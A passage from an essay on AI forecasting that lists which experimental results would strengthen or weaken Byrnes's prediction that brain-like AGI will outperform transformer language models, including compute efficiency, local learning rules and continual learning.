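The most direct evidence for brain-like AGI would be a brain-inspired design that beat transformers with the same compute and data, and kept or widened its lead across several model sizes. It would not matter whether the design used backpropagation. If it used a strictly local learning rule, its success would also overturn the main finding about such rules so far. Near-parity on small photographs, which some local rules have already reached without labels, should raise confidence much less.

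Evidence of unusual efficiency would support Byrnes in particular. One example would be a system that starts from random weights, uses at most about 10²² operations, and learns a range of difficult skills on its own from a human amount of experience. A partial success would also count, since Byrnes's forecast implies that the advantage should be visible at small scale. Each year that well-funded groups look for such a system without finding one should lower confidence in the forecast a little.

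A language model that passed the linear-algebra test would do more to weaken the case for brain-like AGI, because it would show continual learning, the main ability that Byrnes thinks only a different kind of AI can have. A brain-like design would then have to compete on cost alone. A language model that built a large company by itself would have a similar effect. If much larger language models still failed the test, that would support Byrnes's view that they lack something, but not the view that copying the brain is the way to supply it.

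If neuroscientists proved that the cortex approximates backpropagation through many layers, it would be more likely that engineers could build a brain-like system with existing tools. But a thousandfold reduction in compute would be less likely to come from the learning rule, and more likely to come from the brain's objectives, architecture and experience.
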